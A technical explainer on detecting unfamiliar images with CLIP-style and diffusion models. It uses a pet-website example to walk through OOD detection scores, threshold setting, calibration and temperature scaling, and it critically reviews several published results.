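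Higher accuracy also doesn't reliably indicate better detection. Adaloglou and colleagues found that CLIP models with better features tend to be better at both classification and detection, but extra training can improve classification without improving detection. On a dataset of dishes, Ming and colleagues raised accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5% by fine-tuning, while AUROC with MSP was 99.5%, about the same as MCM's 99.4%. AUROC had little room to improve in that case, but extra training can make detection much worse on harder tests.

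Zhu and colleagues tested whether the detector could tell unusual images of the known classes, such as sketches and artworks, from images of new classes. The table compares AUROC on that test with accuracy on ordinary images of the known classes.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No training, MCM | not reported | 75.66% |
| No training, energy change | not reported | 78.68% |
| CoOp | 82.11% | 72.94% |
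| LoCoOp | 82.14% | 70.03% |
| NegPrompt | 81.46% | 60.86% |
| GalLoP | 84.51% | 56.97% |
| Energy-change training | 81.52% | 81.90% |

GalLoP, which learns several prompts for whole images and for regions, had the highest accuracy but was the worst at detection. The comparison may be unfair to NegPrompt, because Zhu and colleagues scored it with GL-MCM instead of its own formula. But CoOp, scored with MCM, also did worse than CLIP without extra training. A likely reason is that the prompts adapted to ordinary photographs, so a sketch of a known class looked unfamiliar.

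Other results are more favourable to light training. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) compared several methods that train only a small number of parameters and found that they can detect OOD images significantly better than CLIP without extra training. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) tries to limit the harm from extra training by keeping a frozen copy of "a photo of a" alongside the learned prompt, so the detector can still use what CLIP learned beforehand.

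## Setting a threshold and reading the score as a probability

All these scores rank images from most to least familiar. To use a score, the pet website has to pick a threshold and set aside uploads that fall below it. It may also want to tell visitors "dog, 90% sure", which is accurate only if about 90% of the labels shown with that message are right. A score can be good for one of these purposes and useless for the other.

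### Ranking images and stating a probability

Suppose the website sorts photographs into 100 breeds and users upload photographs of eight pets, which it labels correctly, and two wolves. MCM at temperature 1 might give each pet a score of 0.0112 and each wolf 0.0105. Every pet scores higher than every wolf, so AUROC is 100%. But read as a probability, 0.0112 would mean that a label has about a 1% chance of being right, even though all eight pet labels are right. A second score might be 0.80 for every upload. This matches the overall accuracy, since eight of the ten labels are right, but the score is the same for pets and wolves, so its AUROC is 50%.

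AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would change neither. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so it depends on the scores' actual values.

The chance that a label is right also differs from the chance that an image belongs to a known class. A husky that CLIP labels "malamute" is in-distribution, but the label is wrong. A wolf belongs to none of the known classes, so every label on the list is wrong. The calibration results below all come from images of known classes, so they can mislead when other images are included. If 100 pet photographs get a confidence of 0.90 and 90 of the labels are right, the confidence is accurate. If 25 wolves also get 0.90, only 90 of 125 labels are right, or 72%.

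Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested MCM with ImageNet as the known classes. Its AUROC was 80.8% for telling right labels from wrong ones, and ranged from 77.4% on textures to 88.5% on house numbers for telling known images from OOD ones. Their method fits a normal distribution to the image vectors of each class, then trains a small network to predict errors from how typical and how ambiguous an image is. It reached an AUROC of 91.2% on wrong labels and 95.1% on textures. AUROC measures only how well scores rank images, so among labels to which the network assigns a 30% risk of error, the share that are wrong may not be 30%.

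### Choosing a threshold from images of the known classes

Papers that report FPR95 usually set the threshold using the test images, but a working system needs a separate set of images for this. The website could score 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs that it has not used for anything else and put the threshold at the 51st lowest score, so that 950 of them, or 95%, pass.

Using more photographs makes the result hold more closely for later uploads. If those uploads resemble the ones in the sample, the share of future pets that pass will typically differ from 95% by about two percentage points with 100 photographs and about 0.7 points with 1,000.

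This procedure requires no OOD images, but it doesn't measure how many of them will pass. A 95% target is also not always sensible. Suppose the website gets 10,000 uploads, of which 100 show something other than a cat or dog, and its detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It will flag 60 of those 100 images along with 495 pets, so a person who checks the flagged uploads will mostly see cats and dogs. Accepting 99% of pets would reduce the 495 to 99 but let more unfamiliar images through.

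A threshold for MCM stops working when the list of classes changes. At temperature 1 the scores are roughly proportional to 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of names, so the range of 0.0100 to 0.0122 for 100 names becomes 0.00100 to 0.00122 for 1,000. A threshold of 0.0105 that worked well with 100 names would reject every image when there are 1,000, and a threshold set with 1,000 names would accept every image when there are 100.

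Even one added name can do this when the list is short. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.25 with "dog" and 0.20 with "cat", its score is 0.512. Adding "rabbit", with a similarity of 0.18, lowers the score to 0.347. With three names and similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, no image can score above 0.38, so a website that kept an old threshold of 0.505, for example, would reject every pet photograph.

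Multiplying the score by *K* removes most of this effect, but not all of it, because a longer list gives each image more chances of a high best match and may also change the average similarity. It is safer to rescore the same photographs with the new list, along with some photographs of the added class, and set a new threshold. This takes little computation because the existing image vectors can be reused.

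### When there are no such images

A new website with no photographs yet can set a threshold using public pictures of cats and dogs. These may be sharper or better framed than the pictures visitors upload, in which case the detector will reject more pets than planned.

Another option is to wait for the first few thousand uploads and set the threshold from their scores, without labelling them. If 2% of uploads are unfamiliar, a threshold that rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of all uploads will reject between 3.1% and 5.1% of the pets, which is close to the target. If 30% are unfamiliar, at least five in six of them will pass. This method therefore requires a rough estimate of how common unfamiliar images are.

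Some of the earlier methods have a built-in cut-off. CLIPN can reject an image when "no dog" scores higher than "dog", and the method that adds random strings rejects an image when one of those strings matches it best. With negative labels, one could reject an image when those labels make up more than half of the softmax total. These rules need no sample images, but nobody can know beforehand what share of pets they will accept. It makes sense to use them only until there are enough real uploads to set a threshold properly.

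### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups, or bins, by their confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels. With *n* predictions and *M* bins,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in bin *m*. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, use ten bins of equal width, which is standard. Here is an invented example with 20 pet photographs, in which only three of the bins contain any predictions:

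| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Correct labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 9 (90%) | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.76 | 3 (60%) | 0.16 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 5 | 0.54 | 4 (80%) | 0.26 |

ECE is 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.13, or 13%. The classifier is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the last. These errors cancel over all 20 photographs, where average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so comparing only those two figures would not reveal the miscalibration.

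A low ECE does not make a score useful. If the classifier had given all 20 photographs a confidence of 0.80, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would give the website no way to choose which labels to check. With MCM at temperature 1, the ECE can be high even when the scores rank images well. If a classifier with 100 names is right 70% of the time and its scores are all near 0.011, its ECE is about 69%.

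### The disagreement over zero-shot CLIP

Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) report in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* that this finding was based mainly on models trained on OpenAI's own data. They compared 127 ImageNet classifiers with 51 zero-shot CLIP models, including some trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. CLIP models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers. Models with similar accuracy could also differ in calibration if they were trained on different subsets.

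*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, a larger study by the same researchers (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), shows that a model can do well on either calibration or detection and much worse on the other. The figures below are averages over several test sets. The last column gives ECE after adjusting the softmax temperature on ImageNet images.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, OOD detection | ECE | ECE, adjusted |
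|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L, OpenAI's data | 72% | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| CLIP-L, LAION-400M | 68% | 86% | 17% | 6% |
| CLIP-L, LAION-2B | 72% | 88% | 11% | 4% |
| CLIP-B, CommonPool-L | 43% | 73% | 6% | 7% |
| ViTamin-L, a related model | 79% | 89% | 21% | 17% |

CLIP-B trained on CommonPool-L, another web collection, classifies fewer than half of the images correctly and detects OOD images poorly, yet its confidence is about as accurate as that of OpenAI's CLIP-L. ViTamin-L is the most accurate model in the table and the best at detection, but its confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average.

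Part of the disagreement is about what counts as good calibration. Levine and colleagues call zero-shot CLIP miscalibrated, but most of the LAION models they tested had an ECE between 3% and 7%, which other researchers consider good. The large errors in Levine and colleagues' tests, around 27%, came from two ResNet-50 versions of CLIP trained on much smaller collections of 12 and 15 million pairs. So CLIP models are not all well calibrated, but the particular one someone is using may well be.

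#### Accuracy as a guide to detection

Training data also affects whether a model's accuracy predicts how well it detects OOD images. Tu and colleagues found that, among CLIP models trained on the same data source, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at OOD detection with MCM. This relation did not hold across sources. At equal accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data did better than LAION models on three of the five OOD collections. In the larger study, a CLIP-B trained on LAION-400M was slightly more accurate than OpenAI's (61% against 59%) but had a worse FPR95 (65% against 57%).

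Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that the training source also changes which images are hard. With the same CLIP-B architecture and the same score, a model trained on LAION-2B wrongly accepted 18.30% of the iNaturalist plants, compared with 23.80% for OpenAI's. On textures, the LAION-2B model did worse, wrongly accepting 55.43% compared with 47.38% for OpenAI's. Someone choosing between two LAION models can reasonably pick the more accurate one, but someone choosing between a LAION model and OpenAI's needs to test both on the kinds of images that matter for their application.

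The relation between accuracy and detection was weak for ImageNet classifiers, and Tu and colleagues found no clear relation for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some of these models became more accurate but worse at detection. Extra training on a larger set of ImageNet classes improved detection, but it didn't improve accuracy much and didn't improve calibration.

### One temperature for many tasks

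The last column of the table comes from temperature scaling, the simplest way to repair calibration. It divides every value that goes into the softmax by the same number *T*:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp\left(100\cos(v,t_k)/T\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(100\cos(v,t_j)/T\right)}$$

The factor of 100 comes from dividing by CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01. One finds *T* by trying values on labelled images and keeping the one that gives the correct labels the highest average log probability. A *T* above 1 makes the model less confident but doesn't change which label is most probable.

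Fitting *T* separately for every task requires labelled images, which zero-shot classification is meant to avoid. Levine and colleagues therefore fitted it once for each CLIP model, on ImageNet with the prompt "a photo of", and reused it on other datasets. For a CLIP-B trained on LAION-400M, this reduced average ECE from 6.34% to 2.22%. Fitting *T* on labelled images from each dataset reduced average ECE to 0.91%. For one of the badly calibrated ResNet-50 models, average ECE was 26.69% before calibration, 7.60% with the *T* fitted on ImageNet, and 2.61% with a *T* fitted on each dataset.

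The best *T* was nearly the same for lists of 10, 100, 397 and 1,000 classes, and for different prompts. For two of the models tested, it was about 1.55 and 1.35. MCM's threshold, by contrast, changes with every added name. A likely reason for the difference is that a softmax near the training temperature estimates the probability that each listed text is the real caption, which already accounts for the length of the list.

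The wolf from the first example had similarities of 0.25 and 0.20. At a *T* of 1.55, CLIP would still label it a dog, but with 96% confidence instead of 99.3%. Temperature scaling corrects confidence among the listed names but cannot add a "none of these" option. A website without photographs of its own can still set a threshold on the calibrated confidence, for example by withholding any label below 80%. A website that wants both a good ranking and a usable probability can compute two scores from the same similarities, one at temperature 1 for the ranking and one at about 0.015 for the probability.

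Adjusted CLIP models also stay better calibrated than other classifiers when the images change. Tu and colleagues fitted *T* on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested the models on several variants of ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the adjustment reduced the calibration error of CLIP models but did not clearly improve other models.

Changing the temperature can reorder images, as it did with the husky, so it may also affect how well the score picks out wrong labels. The effect is often small. Zhou and colleagues found that temperature scaling changed AUROC for this task from 80.8% to 80.7% on ImageNet. But it raised AUROC from 78.3% to 83.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

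#### After prompt learning

A single temperature may fail after prompt learning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, trained CLIP's prompts on some ImageNet classes and tested on those and the rest. The temperature they fitted on the trained classes reduced ECE there from 4.82% to 1.94%, but raised it on the new classes from 1.59% to 3.90%. Prompt learning had left the model underconfident on the trained classes, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence on all classes, including the new ones, where the increase was unwarranted.

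Wang and colleagues found that overconfidence was worst for new class names whose text vectors lay far from those of the trained classes. Their remedy measures how much closer or farther each new name has moved during training. If *d* is the average distance from a name to its nearest trained names before training and *d*′ the distance afterwards, they multiply the softmax inputs by

$$\gamma=\frac{\exp(-d')}{\exp(-d)}=\exp(d-d')$$

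whenever that name wins. A name that has drifted away gets a γ below 1 and therefore a lower confidence. The method needs only the names, so the website could use it when it adds rabbits to a model it has trained on cats and dogs. It improved calibration on new classes for all seven prompt-learning methods they tried.

### How wording changes the score

Two prompts can give similar accuracy but very different confidence. In *C-TPT*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tried 80 ordinary prompts with CLIP and found large differences in ECE among those with similar accuracy. On textures, with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, "a photo of a" gave an accuracy of 40.0% and an ECE of 9.91%, while "an example of" gave 41.1% and 5.20%. On satellite images with CLIP-B, however, the second prompt raised ECE from 7.40% to 13.4% and lowered accuracy slightly.

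Yoon and colleagues link these differences to how far apart the class names lie once the prompt is attached. They measure this spread as the average distance of the *N* text vectors from their mean:

$$\text{ATFD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\|t_i-\bar{t}\,\bigr\|$$

Among prompts whose accuracy was within 3% of the best, those that spread the class names' text vectors further apart tended to have a lower expected calibration error (ECE). The correlation between spread and ECE averaged −0.70 for the ResNet-50 model and −0.76 for CLIP-B. Prompts such as "the nearest shape in this image is" produced similar vectors for all the class names, probably because the long phrase affected each vector more than the class name did.

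It is less clear why spread should help. An image's similarities with two names cannot differ by more than the distance between the names' text vectors, so a larger spread allows more confident predictions. Greater confidence would help an underconfident model but could harm an overconfident one, so the correlation may not hold for every model and dataset.

C-TPT uses the spread to improve the calibration of test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt for each image to make the prediction more certain. Over 11 datasets, this tuning raised CLIP-B's average accuracy from 63.7% to 65.0%, but it also raised ECE from 4.43% to 11.6%. When Yoon and colleagues also rewarded a larger spread during tuning, which needs no labelled images, accuracy was 64.8% and ECE was 5.13%. This kept most of the accuracy gain, although the original fixed prompt was still slightly better calibrated.

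Prompts that improve classification do not reliably improve detection. Tu and colleagues found that, with OpenAI's CLIP-B, averaging 80 prompts instead of using one raised accuracy from 57% to 59% but worsened FPR95 from 55% to 57%. Two of the prompt sets written by language models differed by only two points in accuracy, but one had an FPR95 of 54% and the other 63%.

#### Noisy images and reworded prompts

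Lee and colleagues compared the effects of wording and image quality. They used CLIP-B with ImageNet as the known classes and the usual four OOD datasets. Their score resembled CMA's, with one neutral phrase, such as "an unrelated object", for each known name. On clean images, it had an AUROC of 92.62% and an FPR95 of 32.87%.

In the image test, they added increasingly strong noise and blur to both the known and the OOD images. Most kinds of damage changed AUROC little, even at high strength, though salt-and-pepper noise lowered it more. In the text test, they kept the images and neutral phrases fixed and reworded the prompts for the known classes, using synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures. AUROC tended to fall as the new text vectors got farther from the original ones (correlation −0.42).

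They conclude that detection is robust to image noise but highly fragile to changes in text. The evidence for fragility to text is weaker than that wording suggests. A correlation of −0.42 means that distance from the original prompt explains only about 18% of the variation in AUROC changes, and it does not measure how large those changes were. There is also no common scale for comparing a blurred photograph with a synonym, which may change what a class name covers. They base their further claim about text noise on varying the length and vocabulary of the neutral phrases, and they did not test spelling mistakes or deliberate attacks.

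The right threshold can also change while AUROC stays the same. If blur lowers the scores of pets and wolves by the same amount, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold set on sharp photographs will reject more pets. A website whose visitors upload blurry pictures should include some when it sets the threshold, and should set it again after any change to the prompt.

### Encoders that judge each pair separately

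CLIP's dependence on the list comes from its softmax, which makes texts compete for each image. SigLIP trains a similar pair of encoders without that competition. For every combination of an image and a text in a batch, it makes a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether they belong together:

$$P(\text{match})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-a\cos(v,t)-b\right)}$$

Training adjusts the numbers *a* and *b* along with both encoders. The loss is −log *P* for a real pair and −log(1 − *P*) for any other combination. At test time, the value for "dog" therefore stays the same when "rabbit" is added to the list, and all the values can be low at once. In principle, the website could give a brick wall a low score for "dog" without comparing it with anything else.

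The value is still not the probability that a picture shows a dog. In a batch of *N* pairs, each image has one real text and *N* − 1 others, so by Bayes' rule the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}$$

The last fraction is the ratio CLIP estimates. It was 50 for "dog" and 500,000 for "axolotl" in the earlier examples. With a batch of 32,768 pairs, an ideal encoder would score "dog" at 0.15% for a picture of a dog and "axolotl" at 94% for a picture of an axolotl, though both names are correct. A single threshold for all names would therefore favour rare, distinctive ones. Multiplying the ratio by how often the name occurs in captions would correct for this, but only if those frequencies are known.

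A longer list also makes false matches more likely, even though each name is now scored separately. If each of 100 names had an independent 1% chance of wrongly matching a given image, at least one would match it 63% of the time.

SigLIP models do well when used like CLIP. In the larger study by Tu and colleagues, the base-sized SigLIP had an FPR95 of 50%, compared with 57% for CLIP-B, and the large SigLIP had 40%, compared with 47% for CLIP-L. The large SigLIP had an ECE of 7%, or 4% after temperature scaling, about the same as OpenAI's CLIP-L. The two families also differ in training data, so the loss may not explain SigLIP's lower FPR95. The study didn't test SigLIP's main theoretical advantage, the yes-or-no value it gives each name, because it used MCM, which compares each name with the rest of the list. The toy experiments described earlier give some reason for caution, since encoders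 trained with SigLIP's loss recovered the true ratios much less consistently than those trained with CLIP's. Until someone tests the yes-or-no value on its own, a website that uses SigLIP should choose its threshold from real images, as it would with CLIP.

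## Detecting unfamiliar images with diffusion models

The scores described so far reduce an image to a vector and compare it with names or other images. A diffusion model works on the picture itself, learning to restore images partly hidden by noise. If it has learned only from cats and dogs, it may restore a brick wall less accurately than a dog, and the larger error could flag the wall as unfamiliar without any list of names.

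### Adding and removing noise

Training takes a clean image *x*₀, picks a noise level *t* at random and mixes the image with random noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε contains one random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ᾱₜ is close to 1 at the lowest noise levels, where the picture is almost intact, and close to 0 at the highest, where almost nothing but noise remains. A network ε_θ receives the noisy image and the noise level and predicts the noise. Its training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

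$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\varepsilon}\left\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\right\|^2$$

A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image, since the noising equation can be solved for *x*₀:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.60, ᾱₜ is 0.64 and the noise for that pixel is −0.50. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the network predicts −0.40 instead of −0.50, the restored pixel is (0.18 + 0.6 × 0.40) / 0.8 = 0.525, which is 0.075 too dark.

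To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, does this on a compressed version of the image and then decodes the result into pixels. A text prompt steers each prediction.

### The error in predicting noise

The simplest detection score is the training loss, computed for a new image. The detector adds noise to the upload, lets the network predict it and measures the error. It repeats this with several random draws of noise and averages the results, and a high average suggests an unfamiliar image. Measuring the error in the restored image instead gives the same ranking at any one noise level, because

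$$\|\hat{x}_0-x_0\|^2=\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\|^2$$

and the fraction is the same for every image. The choice affects only how much weight each noise level gets in an average over several levels.

At high noise levels, the model has to reconstruct the overall layout of the picture, and at low levels only the fine detail. In *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) used low levels for satellite images, reasoning that familiar and unfamiliar ones have a similar layout.

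A simple test used the error of a diffusion model trained on cloud-free satellite images to detect images with more than 10% cloud. AUROC was 85.1% and FPR95 was 29.1%. However, clouds are bright, and an image's average brightness did slightly better on AUROC, at 88.3%, though worse on FPR95, at 41.6%. A diffusion model's error can therefore provide useful information, but a measurement that takes much less computation may provide nearly as much.

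#### Why simple images look familiar

With suitable weights for the noise levels, the loss also gives an approximate likelihood, an estimate of how probable the image is under the training data. This likelihood can fail badly as a detection score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) tests it with a model trained on CIFAR-10, the small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When house numbers were the OOD images, AUROC was 9.1%, which means that a house number got a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 picture about 91% of the time. When the model was trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures were the OOD images, AUROC was 99.0%.

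One explanation from earlier research is that likelihood depends strongly on how complex an image is. A photo of a house number usually has large smooth areas whose pixels are easy to predict, whatever images the model was trained on. The pet website could have the same problem if a photo of a blank wall were easier to restore than one of a long-haired dog.

### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

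A detector can have the model rebuild the image over many steps instead of measuring a single prediction. DDPM-OOD, which Graham and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds noise to an image, has the model remove it and measures how much the result differs from the original. LMD, another method from 2023, hides part of the image and has the model fill the gap. A model trained only on cats and dogs might fill a hole in a picture of a wolf with part of a dog's face, and the mismatch with the original would indicate that the image is unfamiliar.

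The method needs a moderate amount of noise. With very little, the original is still visible and the model can restore almost any image. If there is too much, the model may restore even a familiar image, such as a dog, as a different dog, and the error will be high too.

Random noise also makes the score vary between runs. Le Bellier and Audebert avoid this with ODEED, which turns the image into noise along a fixed path and then follows the same path back. A perfect model would return the original exactly, so any difference comes from errors in the model or in the numerical steps. They report that ODEED clearly outperformed other methods at recognising satellite images of floods, a near-OOD task.

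*Diffusion Denoising Process for Perceptron Bias in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Ren et al., 2022) passes the original and rebuilt images through an ordinary classifier and compares its internal features for each, rather than comparing pixels. The diffusion model tends to keep images of known classes within their class and to pull other images towards known classes. In one example, it turns a banana into a yellow aeroplane. The classifier may overlook what is odd about the original, but its features change sharply when the banana becomes an aeroplane. With ImageNet as the known data and a collection of other species as the OOD data, this method reached an AUROC of 85.7%, compared with 77.4% for the best earlier method.

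### The path from image to noise

Most of these detectors need a diffusion model trained on the known classes, so each new task requires a new model. Heng and colleagues' method, DiffPath, uses one model for many tasks. It looks at the path an image takes as the model gradually turns it into noise:

1. Convert the image into noise in about ten steps, following a fixed path like ODEED's, and record the network's noise prediction at each step.
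2. Measure how large the predictions are, which shows how fast the image moves along the path, and how much they change between steps, which shows how sharply the path bends.
3. Do the same for a set of images of the known classes, and fit a probability distribution to their measurements.
4. Flag a new image if its measurements are improbable under that distribution.

The change between steps is approximately

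$$\frac{\partial\varepsilon_\theta}{\partial t}\approx\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_{t+\Delta t},\,t+\Delta t)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t)}{\Delta t}$$

and costs nothing extra, because the network has already computed both predictions. The distribution in step 3 is necessary because the theory behind the method implies only that the measurements differ between kinds of image. It does not say whether unfamiliar images will have higher or lower values.

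With a model trained on ImageNet, the overall size of the changes alone separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 96.5%. But it did not separate CIFAR-10 pictures from their negatives, which follow the same path with the signs reversed. The full version therefore uses six numbers, the sums of the first, second and third powers of the predictions and of their changes. The odd powers keep the signs, and AUROC on the negatives rose from 50.0% to 99.4%.

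The table shows some of the AUROC figures that Heng and colleagues report, including those from their own runs of the older methods. The average covers twelve pairs of datasets, with CIFAR-10, house numbers or celebrity faces as the known data. MSMA also uses the size of the noise predictions but needs a separate model for each known dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Average | Network runs per image |
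|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 9.1% | 52.1% | 68.9% | 1,000 |
| DDPM-OOD | 39.0% | 53.6% | 74.6% | 350 |
| LMD | 99.2% | 60.4% | 86.5% | 10,000 |
| MSMA | 95.7% | 61.5% | 94.5% | 10 |
| DiffPath, trained on ImageNet | 85.6% | 58.0% | 85.0% | 10 |
| DiffPath, trained on faces | 91.0% | 59.0% | 93.1% | 10 |

DiffPath does well for a method that uses a single model, but the version trained on faces has an advantage. In four of the twelve tests, the known data were the faces it had trained on, and it scored at least 99.8% on each. The two versions' scores were much closer on tests without faces.

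The second column is the most informative for detecting new classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images look alike and differ mainly in what they show. Every method in the table did only a little better than guessing on this pair, while Fort and colleagues reached 89.17% using only CLIP and the ten class names. The high scores elsewhere come from datasets that also differ in style, such as faces and house numbers, so the methods may be detecting the type of photograph more than the class.

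Heng and colleagues also found that resizing alone can make the results look far too good. Their ImageNet model takes images of 64 × 64 pixels. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 pictures to that size blurs them, while shrinking the photographs of celebrity faces does not. DiffPath separated the two sets with an AUROC of 99.9%. When they first shrank the faces to the size of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so that both sets had the same blur, the AUROC fell to 50.2%. The average AUROC over the twelve tests fell from 94.2% to 85.0%.

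Results on two further near-OOD tests were mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the OOD data, DiffPath averaged 60.7%, compared with 90.7% for the best classifier-based method tested. With TinyImageNet as the known data and two harder collections as the OOD data, it reached 84.5%, slightly better than the best classifier-based method at 81.8%. Heng and colleagues suggest that classifiers usually have the advantage on such tasks because their training favors learning the fine differences between classes.

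### Classification by comparing prompts

A text-guided diffusion model can use the list of class names directly. Its noise prediction ε_θ(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) depends on a prompt *c*, and the right prompt should make the noise easier to predict. To classify an upload, the website could add noise to it and measure the error under each class's prompt:

$$e_k=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,\varepsilon}\left\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c_k,t)-\varepsilon\right\|^2$$

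The predicted class is the one with the lowest error. Using the same random noise for every prompt helps, because errors usually vary more between noise draws than between prompts.

A lower error corresponds roughly to a higher probability of the image given the prompt. Treating *e*ₖ as a negative log probability, with a scale *s*, and all classes as equally common gives

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(-e_k/s)}{\sum_j\exp(-e_j/s)}$$

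This is a softmax over the list, so it forces a choice, like CLIP's. Suppose *s* is 1 and a photograph of a dog has an error of 100 with "dog" and 103 with "cat". The share for "dog" is then 95%. A cluttered street scene with errors of 300 and 303 also gets 95% for "dog", although the model predicts the noise in that image far less well with either prompt.

The website could look at the lowest error itself, but this brings back the problem of complexity. A brick wall might have errors of 40 and 43, well below those of any pet, simply because its pattern is easy to restore. A better option may be to compare the error with the error for an empty prompt, *e*_∅. On the same reading of errors as log probabilities,

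$$\frac{e_\varnothing-e_k}{s}\approx\log\frac{p(x\mid c_k)}{p(x)}=\log\frac{p(c_k\mid x)}{p(c_k)}$$

so an image's complexity should largely cancel. The right-hand side is the log of the ratio that CLIP's similarity estimates. If "dog" doesn't make the noise any easier to predict than no prompt at all, the picture probably doesn't show a dog. The difference between two large errors can be very small, though, so estimating it well may take many draws of noise.

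DiffGuard, a method from 2023, looks for a mismatch between an image and its label. *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (Gao, He and Pu, 2024) describes it as using guidance from this "semantic mismatch" to separate known images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. For example, if a classifier labels an image "dog" and a diffusion model redraws it under that label, a real dog should stay much the same, while a wolf should become more like a dog. The wolf's reconstruction would then match the original less closely, which a detector can use as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

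### Joining CLIP with Stable Diffusion

In *Exploiting Diffusion Prior for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) guide the reconstruction with CLIP's image features instead of a class name. Stable Diffusion tries to rebuild the image conditioned on these features, and the detector flags images with a high reconstruction error. A separate zero-shot CLIP step supplies the class label.

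Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on ImageNet images for ten epochs (passes through the data), so the detector is not zero-shot. The fine-tuning needs no class labels, but it needs many images of the known classes. The table compares their results on the usual ImageNet test with the results they list for CLIPN, the method with a second text encoder that learns "no".

| Collection | FPR95, CLIPN | FPR95, CLIP with Stable Diffusion |
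|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 23.94% | 15.03% |
| SUN | 26.17% | 24.95% |
| Places | 33.45% | 33.17% |
| Textures | 40.83% | 41.85% |
| Average | 31.10% | 28.75% |

The average AUROC was 93.25%, compared with 93.10% for CLIPN. Nearly all the improvement in FPR95 came from the plants in iNaturalist. The average FPR95 was still higher than NegLabel's 25.40%.

The paper also overstates some of its results. It reports better figures than CLIPN on every collection and both measures, but its own table shows a worse FPR95 on textures and a worse AUROC on Places. It reports a lead of about 23 points of FPR95 over prompt learning, based on an average of 51.68% for CoOp, but CoOp's four results in the same table average 38.94%, which reduces the lead to about 10 points. The method description specifies greyscale input of 128 × 128 pixels, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment on ImageNet's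 colour photographs.

It is also unclear which part of the method is responsible for its results. CLIP's features describe the image that the diffusion model must reconstruct, so they could help it reconstruct a wolf as well as a dog. Fine-tuning on known classes should counteract this by making the model better at reconstructing those classes in particular. Zhu and colleagues give no results without fine-tuning or without CLIP's features, so the two effects cannot be separated.

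### Models that can reconstruct almost anything

Without fine-tuning or a class prompt, nothing in Stable Diffusion distinguishes the pet website's two classes from other kinds of pictures. The model was trained on about five billion pairs of images and captions from the web, which surely include many wolves. Its reconstruction error might reveal a kind of picture that was missing from that collection, but the website needs to reject kinds that are missing from its own list of classes.

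In the closest experiment, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, gave noisy pictures of textures to a Diffusion Transformer trained only on ImageNet. The model often restored them accurately, although textures were not part of its training data. If a model trained on 1,000 classes can rebuild unfamiliar textures, one trained on the whole web will probably rebuild most everyday pictures.

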